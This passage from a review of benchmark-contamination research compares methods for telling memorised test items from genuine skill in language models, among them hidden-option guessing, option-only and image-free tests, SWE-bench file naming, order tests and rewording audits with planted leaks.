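The right baseline for all five is the same model's success rate on matched unseen items after the same deletion, but few studies have measured it.

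### Hidden options and missing words

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known deletion test, Testset Slot Guessing (TS-Guessing), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. They gave models a multiple-choice question and its correct answer, hid one of the wrong options, and asked for the hidden option's exact wording. A question usually has many possible wrong answers, so reasoning alone shouldn't reveal which one the question writer chose.

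Deng and colleagues made guessing harder by dropping questions with very simple options, such as yes or no, and questions where two options had similar wording. GPT-4 still reproduced the hidden option in 57% of the MMLU questions, and ChatGPT in 52%. Neither exceeded 12% on any of the other five benchmarks.

They also simulated a leak by fine-tuning ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, after which it reproduced almost every hidden option. This shows that the method can detect heavy exposure, but not how often an unexposed model would pass, because they didn't try the method on unseen questions.

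One example from Deng and colleagues suggests that a model could guess a hidden option without remembering it. The question asks which of four options is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The answer is China, and ChatGPT correctly supplied the hidden option, "Drug traffickers". Only a few kinds of threatening nonstate actor come readily to mind, and drug traffickers are one of them, although Deng and colleagues argue that the list of possible wrong options may be infinite.

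*Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) found that questions in some MMLU subjects have similar or identical options, so a model shown a few example questions could easily produce the options of others, which led to many false positives. After removing every question with an option that appeared twice, the study classed about 7% of the remaining 14,006 questions as memorised by each of three small open models.

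More recently, *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used TS-Guessing to test Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance. All three models guessed far fewer hidden options than on existing benchmarks in similar fields. Exposure to the existing benchmarks could explain the difference, but the paper didn't match the new questions to the old ones, and the new questions' wrong options may be harder to predict.

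Deng and colleagues also hid a key word in questions from TruthfulQA. For example, a model had to complete "Where did … cookies originate?" with "fortune". GPT-4 found the missing word 17% of the time and Claude 2 23%. When the prompt included the link to the question's source, these rates rose to 29% and 37%. The link may have helped the models recall the question, but a web address can also contain the missing word. And "fortune" is a natural guess even without a link, because people often ask where fortune cookies come from.

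### Options without the question

A model that can choose the right answer without seeing the question seems to be remembering it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested how far a model could get by learning what right answers look like. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose from the options alone, then tested it on questions they had kept out of the fine-tuning. These are some of the results, in percent:

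| Benchmark | Random guessing | Model trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 |

Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning and 41% after it. The fine-tuning data didn't include the answers to the test questions, so the model must have learned general differences between right and wrong options. Some of the original 23% could be memory, because the questions may have been in the model's earlier training data.

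MMLU-Pro's developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, which seems to have made the right ones easier to spot. A classifier scored 41% using only patterns in the options, 31 points above the 10% expected from guessing. An auditor who compared a model's score with 10% could therefore mistake a gain from patterns for memory. A better classifier might find more patterns, so 41% is only a lower bound on the score possible without memory.

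Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to isolate memory by keeping the question but making the options impossible to tell apart, for instance by leaving them all blank or writing the right answer in all four. The model then had to name the letter of the right option, which it could do reliably only if it had seen the question before.

Given only the answer options, four open models tested on three benchmarks beat a strategy of always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of the 12 combinations, by up to 33 points. When the options were indistinguishable, the models beat it in only one combination, and barely. Exact memory of the benchmarks therefore doesn't explain the high scores. However, a model that remembered the text of an answer but not its letter would also score poorly when the options were indistinguishable.

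Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that newer models can do well without the question too. All 12 models they tested scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers also read 180 of the models' reasoning traces, in which the models often recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question.

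In one case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. The hidden question asked which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, so the engine was correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

When the models tried to infer the missing ARC question, their guess had the same meaning as the original in 83% of the cases where they chose the right answer and 9% of the cases where they didn't. None of the guesses matched the original word for word. The matches in meaning could come from skilful inference or imprecise memory, and Balepur and colleagues say they can't rule out leakage.

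### Image questions without the image

Benchmarks of visual understanding have the same problem. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a text-only model can learn from a benchmark's own questions. They divided each benchmark into five parts, trained the model on the text of four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every question.

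On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and rooms in videos, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. Over half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer 2, so a model can improve its score a lot without watching the videos. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, training made almost no difference, even though GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images.

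Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's result mostly to knowledge from its original training. That knowledge could include facts about the subject and MMMU questions that were in the training data. Their method separates a model's prior knowledge from what it can learn from the test's patterns, but it doesn't distinguish general knowledge from memory of the test.

The scores of newer models are just as hard to interpret. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on six visual benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with the images and 48% without them, although the benchmark's developers had tried to filter out questions that text-only models could answer.

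Asadi and colleagues tested whether a model could answer incomplete questions without having seen the test. They took a text-only model that predated ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, and trained it on the public training questions with the images removed. On a private test set, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model almost certainly relied on patterns in the questions, because it could not have memorised the private ones. A high score without images is therefore weak evidence that test items leaked.

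The wording of the prompt also affects scores. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess. An auditor who used only that wording would have underestimated how many questions the model could answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question. But lucky guesses alone would remove many good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. So a correct answer to one incomplete question doesn't show that the question is flawed or leaked.

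### Naming the file to fix

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that software engineers selected from SWE-bench for their clear descriptions and fair tests. Each task gives a model a real bug report, called an issue, and the code of one of 12 public Python projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the project's name and the issue, and asked for the path of the file that needed fixing.

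OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the benchmark's tasks. On tasks from seven other popular projects, the best score was 53% according to the paper's text, though its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Excluding issues that mention the file path, o3 scored 70% on the benchmark and 47% outside it.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember both individual tasks and the benchmark's projects. Their comparison with newer issues from the same projects supports this, because o3 scored only 59% on them. But engineers chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly for their clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess. Projects outside the benchmark may also have more files with similar purposes, or less predictable file names.

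They also gave models the code just before each fix and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. This suggests memory more strongly than naming a file does, but they didn't run the test on unseen tasks, and some fixes are short enough to guess.

### The repeat with matched controls

Yang and colleagues, whose paper also introduced the provenance card for agent benchmarks, repeated the file-naming test with better controls in October 2026. They started with 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and paired each with a bug fix from the same project that wasn't in any version of SWE-bench. In each pair, the two fixes had to:

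- have entered the project within a year of each other
- differ by at most one in the number of files changed
- have issues that differed in length by at most 200 words.

The pairs were chosen without reference to any model's answers. One task had no suitable partner, which left 199 pairs. Matching within projects matters because a model may have learned the layout of Django much better than that of a less popular project.

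They then screened out issues that gave away the answer. At least one correct path or file name appeared in 63 of the benchmark issues and 57 of the control issues. If either issue in a pair contained one, they dropped both, so that the screening couldn't favour one side. This removed 98 pairs. They removed one more pair because both fixes addressed the same bug, leaving 100 pairs.

Each model could name up to three files. GPT-4.1 named a correct one for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls, a gap of 10 points with a 95% interval from −3 to +23. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%, a gap of 7 points with an interval from −7 to +21. Both gaps are in the same direction as the one Liang and colleagues reported, but chance could explain them.

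GPT-4.1's gap rose to 16 points (interval 2 to 30) when only its first choice counted. But that gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave each project equal weight, and the first-choice score wasn't the main measure they had chosen in advance.

If the controls had been unseen, the formula above would put the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 remembered at (0.71 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 26%. Using the ends of the interval for the gap gives a range of 0% to 59%. The study was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. With an interval this wide, the true gap would have had to be about 19 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is larger than the 16-point gap the original study found for GPT-4.1 between SWE-bench Verified and the other projects.

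The controls were public before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have memorized some of them too, which would shrink the gap. The benchmark's clearer issues could have widened the gap. The screening also left mostly short issues. Those kept from the benchmark averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed, so the results may not apply to the full benchmark.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues asked the models to reconstruct the fix itself. An answer counted as a success only if it contained an exact, fairly long line from the accepted fix. Only 42 pairs had suitable lines on both sides, and just 3 of 168 answers contained a match.

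The researchers checked the program by reading a sample of the answers. They judged that five reproduced something specific to the accepted fix, and the program had caught only one of these. Both of the matches it found for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were false alarms. Because the program was unreliable, its low count does not show that models rarely reproduce fixes, and the researchers left the question unresolved.

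### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty tasks. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them.

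The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the statement that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. Knowledge from training seems to have helped the model solve a task it couldn't have solved from the description alone.

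OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to draw out details, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. Each of the three tested models reproduced the fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks.

The published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and produced the bug's description and the exact change to the code. The number says nothing about the bug, so this is hard to explain without memory.
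- GPT-5.2 received part of a description saying that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the correct new condition, which also covered a missing password. A programmer might guess much of this from the hint.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. But these were lines that the fix deleted, so the model could have learned them from any earlier copy of the project without ever seeing the fix.

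These examples show that the models were trained on at least some of the material. OpenAI also concludes that rising scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure. The evidence for this broader claim is thin, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the models reproduced or estimate how many points exposure added. Even so, the faulty tests are a good enough reason to retire the benchmark for the strongest models.

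In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), experts revealed each issue to a model a little at a time and judged whether its answers contained details it hadn't yet been shown. For every model, they found such details in more than 65% of tasks, and recall of the actual fix or its tests in more than 18%. But the larger figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model can often infer, and Chen and colleagues don't report using the same procedure on issues the models couldn't have seen.

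OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its contamination checks had found fewer and milder cases there. OpenAI later reported that the best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. The new version prevents agents from looking up solutions during the test, but the original fixes are still public and older than the models, so the models may still have memorised them in training.

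### What each result justifies

A model's success on incomplete questions is good evidence of exposure if it succeeds clearly less often on matched unseen questions with the same deletion. Without such a control, beating random guessing isn't enough. The missing material has to be so long or arbitrary that guessing it is implausible, as when a model produces a bug description from an identification number.

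Even clear evidence of exposure doesn't show that the score is inflated. In the real SWE-bench test, a model can search the project's code, so remembering which file to fix may only save it some time.

Failure on incomplete questions is much weaker evidence that a model is clean. The model may remember an item only when it sees the full text, or it may not follow the unusual instructions. Deng and colleagues found that most of the other open models they tried tended to give the correct answer when asked for the hidden wrong one, so a low success rate for such a model is little evidence about its memory. Later training can also make a model less likely to recite what it has memorized, as may have happened with Qwen3 on MATH-500.

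A model's failure to complete the question is stronger evidence that it hasn't memorized the benchmark if the same test has detected a planted leak of realistic size in a similar model. TS-Guessing detected contamination almost perfectly after ChatGPT was fine-tuned directly on MMLU. But that gave the model much more exposure to the benchmark than a few copies scattered through its original training data would, so the result doesn't show that TS-Guessing would detect an ordinary leak.

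## How rewording and perturbation tests are run and controlled

An auditor can also leave a question complete and change its wording, content or position. For example, a benchmark might ask how many pencils Ana has if she buys 3 boxes of 12. A reworded version describes the same purchase differently, and the answer is still 36. A version with 4 boxes of 15 has a new answer, 60. The auditor can also move the question elsewhere in the benchmark's file or reorder its answer options.

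These changes test for different kinds of memory, and each can give a misleading result for a model that has never seen the benchmark:

| What changes | Right answer | Sign of memory | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Same | Lower score on the new wording | The new wording is harder to follow |
| Numbers or conditions | Different | Lower score, or the old answer | The new version is harder, or the model reasons poorly |
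| Order of the items | Same | The model finds the published order more probable | The published order follows a pattern |
| Order of the options | Same text, new letter | The model chooses the old letter | The model favours certain positions |

### Changed numbers and conditions

A model that has memorised only the answer to a question will get it wrong when the numbers change. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 new versions of the same 100-question test. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new versions. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did.

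Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also argued that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. But the new questions may simply have been harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in a similar range, but *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the new numbers tended to be larger.

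Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models without treating the 50 versions of a question as independent evidence. Only eight models did significantly worse on the new versions, and for four of them the drop was no longer significant after an adjustment for the size of the numbers. Some of the nonsignificant drops could still be real, because each model answered only 100 original questions, and a difference of a few points is easy to miss in a sample that small.

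The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code and left the arithmetic to an interpreter, so it probably struggled with the larger numbers. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. They inferred these causes from the models' answers and didn't examine the models' internal workings.

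Such changes may hardly affect newer models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and modified GSM-Symbolic problems, and the model's accuracy fell by only 1.3 points when it reasoned in words. A small drop isn't always reassuring, though. *MathRobust-LV* (2025), a benchmark of linguistic variations on mathematics problems, notes that a model with a low original score can improve on the variants without being robust.

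Scores still drop sharply when harder tasks are modified. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. On the 89 tasks the two benchmarks share, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models are overfitted to the original tasks. But the two drops are similar in size, as we would also expect if the modified tasks were harder for every model. Testing a model that had seen neither version would help distinguish between these explanations.

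A model that keeps giving the old answer after a task is edited is more informative. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one.

General knowledge can explain some of these cases. When given the task of harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Harmony textbooks give conventional ranges for the four voices, so the model could have learned them there.

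An auditor who changes a test's correct answers also has to check that the new answers differ from the old ones. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and counts how often models still give the ordinary answer. For 400 of its 2,025 questions, the new rule produced the same answer as ordinary arithmetic. Qwen2.5 72B, given no examples of the new rule, scored 19.8% on the full set and zero without those 400 questions.

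### The published order of the items

Reordering a benchmark's items gives a much cleaner comparison than rewording them, because their text stays the same. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) compare the probability a model assigns to a benchmark file in its published order and in shuffled orders. If the published order is random, a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability, on average, than the shuffled orders. A model trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, which would make the published order more probable.

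If k of m shuffled orders are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, for example, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Reaching one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a cheaper version. They divide the file into groups of neighbouring items, typically 50 groups, and shuffle the items only within each group. For each group, they calculate

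s = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

Without exposure, s should average zero across the groups, and a t-test checks whether it is higher.

A shuffled copy of a benchmark works as a control because it contains the same items as the published file, so it can't be harder, newer or differently worded. The only requirement is that the published order was arbitrary. If the publisher sorted the items by topic or numbered them, even a model that had never seen the benchmark might assign a higher probability to that order.

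Oren and colleagues checked for this with BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical text, and with GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The test flagged one or both models on 14 of MMLU's 57 files, so the researchers excluded those files. They advise benchmark authors to shuffle their items before release and to announce that they did.

To check the test against known leaks, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared 10 or more times, with p-values below one in a billion. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

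An audit of four public models found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the easier part of ARC. The paper advises caution about this result because it is only borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The order test can miss a leak if the training data contained only a few of the items, reworded copies, or the items in a different order. A positive result shows that the model was exposed to the items, but not how much that exposure raised its score. The test also needs token probabilities, so outsiders can rarely use it on the leading commercial models.

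A model can also reproduce the order of the test questions in its own output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the next questions in the test set, in order and with their answers. In one HumanEval question, it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

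Across all its runs, this model reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The researchers counted only complete matches, but even these need checking. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, but its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can sometimes produce one from the other.

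*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculates scores by marking every item a model reproduced as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which takes it from first to last among the four models, and its HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%. This method overcorrects, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked items anyway.

Shuffling the answer options tests only whether a model has memorized the letter or position of the right answer. In one of their planted leaks, Opoku and Banahene trained a model on records ending in an answer letter, and it then chose the first-listed option for 68% of the trained items and 19% of unseen ones. A model that has memorized the text of the right option would pass this test, because the text moves with the option. Auditors also need to shuffle the options of unseen questions to check whether the model favours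 certain positions anyway.

### Why rewording needs a control

Unlike shuffling, rewording changes the text that the model has to understand. The score can therefore change even if the model has never seen the benchmark, and this change is the form gap.

Rewording can lower scores even without contamination. The clearest example is HellaSwag, where clean models scored 21 points lower on the reworded items. Each item gives the start of a passage and asks which ending fits best, and HellaSwag's creators chose wrong endings that would fool language models. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng attribute the gap to these endings, which became harder for every model when reworded. An auditor who treated the raw gap as contamination would have wrongly judged all these clean models to be contaminated.

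Xiao and Cheng correct for this by subtracting the gap measured on a clean version of the same model. The corrected gap averaged 18.7 points for Llama-2 models fine-tuned on the original test items of one of four benchmarks, and −1.2 points for models fine-tuned only on the official training questions. The method failed when the models had trained on the reworded test items, because they then did better on the new wording, which made the corrected gap −9.1 points.

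The form gap matters less for rankings if it affects every model about equally. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by score on the original items and again by score on the reworded ones, and the two rankings correlated at 0.997. But this comparison can't detect contamination that all the models share.

Opoku and Banahene tried a test that treats the published and reworded versions of a question as interchangeable, just as the order test treats different orders. A form gap of 8.8 points caused this test to detect a difference in 69% of simulated audits without contamination.

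### How CleanScore separates the two gaps

Outsiders rarely have a clean version of the model they want to audit, so CleanScore, an audit by Opoku and Banahene, estimates the form gap with unpublished questions.

Each benchmark item has one public form, its original wording, and two fresh forms, which are new wordings with the same facts, numbers and answer. The gap for an item is the model's score on the public form minus its average score on the fresh forms. If the model gets the public form and one fresh form right, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average over all the items is the observed gap, which has two parts:

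observed gap = exposure effect + form gap

The exposure effect here includes only the advantage tied to the published wording. Any benefit that carries over to the fresh forms cancels out, and the planted leaks suggest that this benefit can be a large share of the total.

To estimate the form gap, the auditor writes a control bank of new questions and rewords them by the same rules used for the benchmark. No model can have seen these questions, so any gap between scores on the original and reworded versions must come from the wording or from chance. The benchmark's form gap may differ from the control bank's, so the auditor sets an allowance, ρ, for the largest difference they consider plausible.

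Suppose the observed gap lies between L and U, and the control gap between L꜀ and U꜀. The interval for the exposure effect is then

from L − U꜀ − ρ to U − L꜀ + ρ

The lower end uses the smallest observed gap and the largest form gap, and the upper end uses the reverse. For the result to have 95% confidence, each of the two input intervals must have 97.5% confidence.

For example, suppose the observed gap is between 0.04 and 0.14, the control gap is between −0.05 and 0.07, and the allowance is 0.02. The estimated effect of exposure then ranges from 0.04 − 0.07 − 0.02 = −0.05 to 0.14 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.21. The model clearly does better on the published wording, but this doesn't prove contamination, because exposure could have added as much as 21 points or nothing.

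The control bank is the largest source of this uncertainty. If the auditor knew the control gap was exactly 0.01, the middle of its interval, the interval for the exposure effect would run from 0.01 to 0.15 and exclude zero. Opoku and Banahene recommend a control bank at least as large as the sample of benchmark items.

A larger bank doesn't help with the allowance, which is a judgement. In a simulation where the two form gaps really differed by 0.05, an interval with no allowance contained the true exposure effect 44.5% of the time. An allowance of 0.05 raised this to more than 99.9% but made the interval about twice as wide.

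### The audit of five open models

Opoku and Banahene registered the rules of their main audit before giving any of the models the questions. They drew 200 items at random from GSM8K and 200 from ARC's harder set, and wrote control banks of 60 arithmetic and 40 science questions. Under these rules, they would report a sign of exposure only if both the observed gap and the estimated exposure effect were clearly different from zero, with an allowance of two points.

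A language model from outside the audited families drafted the new versions of the test items. For GSM8K, it changed the names, objects and sentence structure. For ARC, it reworded only the question and kept the answer options, so the audit couldn't detect whether a model had memorised an option. A program checked that the numbers and answers were unchanged, and the researchers read some of the new versions after they had the results.

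For 21 of the GSM8K items, at least one rewrite was nearly a copy of the original, because the program checked for similarity only on ARC. Leaving these items out changed no model's gap by more than 1.3 points.

None of the five models showed a sign of exposure on either benchmark. The largest gap was 4.5 points, for SmolLM2-1.7B on GSM8K, with a margin of error of 5.8 points. The intervals for the exposure effect all included zero, but they were 23 to 44 points wide, so these results do not rule out substantial effects.

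In the GSM8K run, Opoku and Banahene limited each answer to 320 tokens, and the models often reached that limit before finishing. This could distort the gap if one wording led to longer answers than another. The two Qwen models also rarely used the expected answer format.

The researchers therefore ran GSM8K again with a limit of 768 tokens and a program that accepted the other format. They announced each rerun in advance and reported it alongside the original results:

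| Model | Answers cut off in first run (%) | Published-wording score, first run (%) | Published-wording score, rerun (%) | Gap, first run (points) | Gap, rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3 | 72.0 | 86.5 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | +4.5 | +3.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7 | 47.5 | 69.5 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
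| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8 | 71.0 | 93.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 22 points, but its gap hardly changed, because the problem had affected both wordings about equally. None of the gaps in the rerun was significant either. SmolLM2 still ran out of space on 12 answers, 11 of them to fresh forms. Counting all 12 as correct would shrink its gap from 3.8 points to 1.5.

In the first run on ARC, a model's answer was the option whose text it gave the highest probability. In the rerun, the models wrote the letter of their answer instead. Some models scored much higher, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from 59% to 90%, and again no model showed a sign of exposure.

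The control bank gave less consistent results. SmolLM2's control gap on the science questions was −8.8 points with the first scoring method and +8.8 with the second, although the questions and wordings were the same. Opoku and Banahene calculate that if they had treated the first figure as exact, the audit would have reported an exposure effect of 5 to 15 points. That finding would have rested on a very uncertain estimate of the form gap, because there were only 40 control questions.

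They later registered a larger audit, with 800 GSM8K items and 900 control questions, but had not run it when they published the paper.

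## Does a score that survives rewording show a clean benchmark?

Rewording a benchmark's questions reveals contamination only if the model's memory is tied to the wording it trained on. If the memory carries over to new wording, a contaminated model can score the same on both versions and appear clean. Researchers can check for this by deliberately training a model on known test items and measuring how much of the gain remains after rewording.

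Some experiments support the reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues put the MATH test set in the training data of small models, then reworded the problems. Even models trained on 316 copies of the test set solved at most 0.02% of the reworded problems, no more than models that had never seen it, so a rewording test would have revealed the whole leak. However, these models had at most 344 million parameters and could hardly do any competition mathematics, so they could get a problem right only by reciting its solution. A more capable model may be able to use what it learned from one version of a problem to solve another.

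### Planted leaks in four models

After finding no sign of exposure in their CleanScore audit, Opoku and Banahene tested how much contamination such an audit would miss. They used four models from different families, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They randomly chose 100 of the audit's 200 GSM8K items, mixed the published wordings into a set of 1,000 fine-tuning records, and trained each model on the set three times over. They kept the other 100 items out of training as controls. The training data contained no reworded version of any item.

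The controls matter because fine-tuning can change a model's performance on everything. In the first run, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by nine points on the control items and rose by about 15 points on the leaked ones. Without the leak, the leaked items would probably have lost nine points too, so the effect of the leak was larger than 15 points:

effect = change on leaked items − change on control items = 15 − (−9) = 24 points

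This calculation, called a difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the leak. That is reasonable because Opoku and Banahene chose the leaked items at random. On new wordings of the same items, the effect was 17.5 points. An audit that compares the original and new wordings can detect only the 6.5-point difference between the two effects.

They trained each model four times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the records. These are the average effects, in percentage points:

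| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewordings | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About 76% of the average gain carried over to the rewordings, so a rewording test can't detect that part. The 95% interval for this share runs from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means the model gained more on the new wordings than on the leaked one, as StableLM did. More training runs wouldn't narrow the interval much, because every run used the same 200 items.

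The gap between wordings also poorly predicted the size of the leak's effect. In three of the models, the gap was between 8.5 and 9.9 points, but gains on the leaked wording ranged from 12.5 to 46 points. In StableLM, the gap was negative even though the leak had raised accuracy by 18 points. Opoku and Banahene also ran the full audit on the contaminated Qwen model from the first run and found no sign of exposure.

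The results for individual models are less certain than the average. For Qwen and SmolLM2, the interval for the gain on rewordings includes zero, though only just for Qwen. Part of OLMo's large effect is protection from damage, since the model lost 34 points on the control items in its first run.

The leak may also have affected the control items. In an earlier trial, Opoku and Banahene trained two smaller models on the published wordings of 60 of 120 arithmetic items, and the small advantage for published wordings spread to the other 60. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar spread with MuSR. If training on the leaked items also raises scores on the controls, a difference in differences underestimates the total effect.

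### A leak that failed and a leak that the audit missed

Opoku and Banahene also planted leaks of ARC questions in StableLM. Their first attempt failed. Accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked items and rose by 4 on the controls, an effect of −22 points.

This was the leak whose training records ended with an answer letter, which taught the model to favour the first-listed option. That option was right only about a quarter of the time, and the scoring method compares the options' texts without showing the model any letters.

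The training seemed to go well, with the loss falling from 1.01 to 0.16. Opoku and Banahene caught the failure because they had decided in advance that the leak must raise accuracy on the trained wording by at least five points. Without this check, they could have concluded that a leak on ARC has no effect on reworded questions, when they hadn't inflated the score at all. Anyone who plants a leak should first confirm that it raises accuracy on the exact items the model trained on, using the same scoring method as the audit.

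In the second attempt, Opoku and Banahene replaced the letter with the text of the right option. The leak raised accuracy by 49 points on the published wording and by 51 points on the audit's rewordings. The gap was therefore −2 points, with an interval from −11 to +7, and the audit would have missed the leak. The rewordings keep the answer options, so the model could still choose the text it had memorised. It got all 100 leaked items right in their published form and 98 of them in the reworded form.

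The researchers had promised to run no more ARC experiments after the first attempt, whatever the outcome. They say they broke that promise because the fault was in the method and anyone could verify it from the code. That seems reasonable, and they published both attempts in full so that readers can disregard the second.

Rewording the options as well would have revealed part of the leak. Across four training runs, accuracy on fully reworded items still rose by an average of 20 points, compared with 48 on the published wording. An audit comparing the two versions would have found a gap of about 28 points and missed the other 20 points of the gain. A language model screened the fully reworded items for errors, but no person has checked them. When Opoku and Banahene repeated the fine-tuning without any leaked items, none of the effects exceeded two points, so the fine-tuning procedure alone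 doesn't explain the gains.

### Larger models and leaks of reworded items

Gains also carry over to new wordings in larger models. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned models on general instructions mixed with benchmark items, each included three times. They compared each model with a clean version that had trained on the same number of examples but no benchmark items. These are the differences in accuracy on MMLU, in percentage points:

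| Model | Leaked wording | Unseen paraphrases of leaked items | Other MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +44.1 | +44.1 | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | +23.5 | +20.1 | +7.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | +34.5 | +33.6 | +12.0 |
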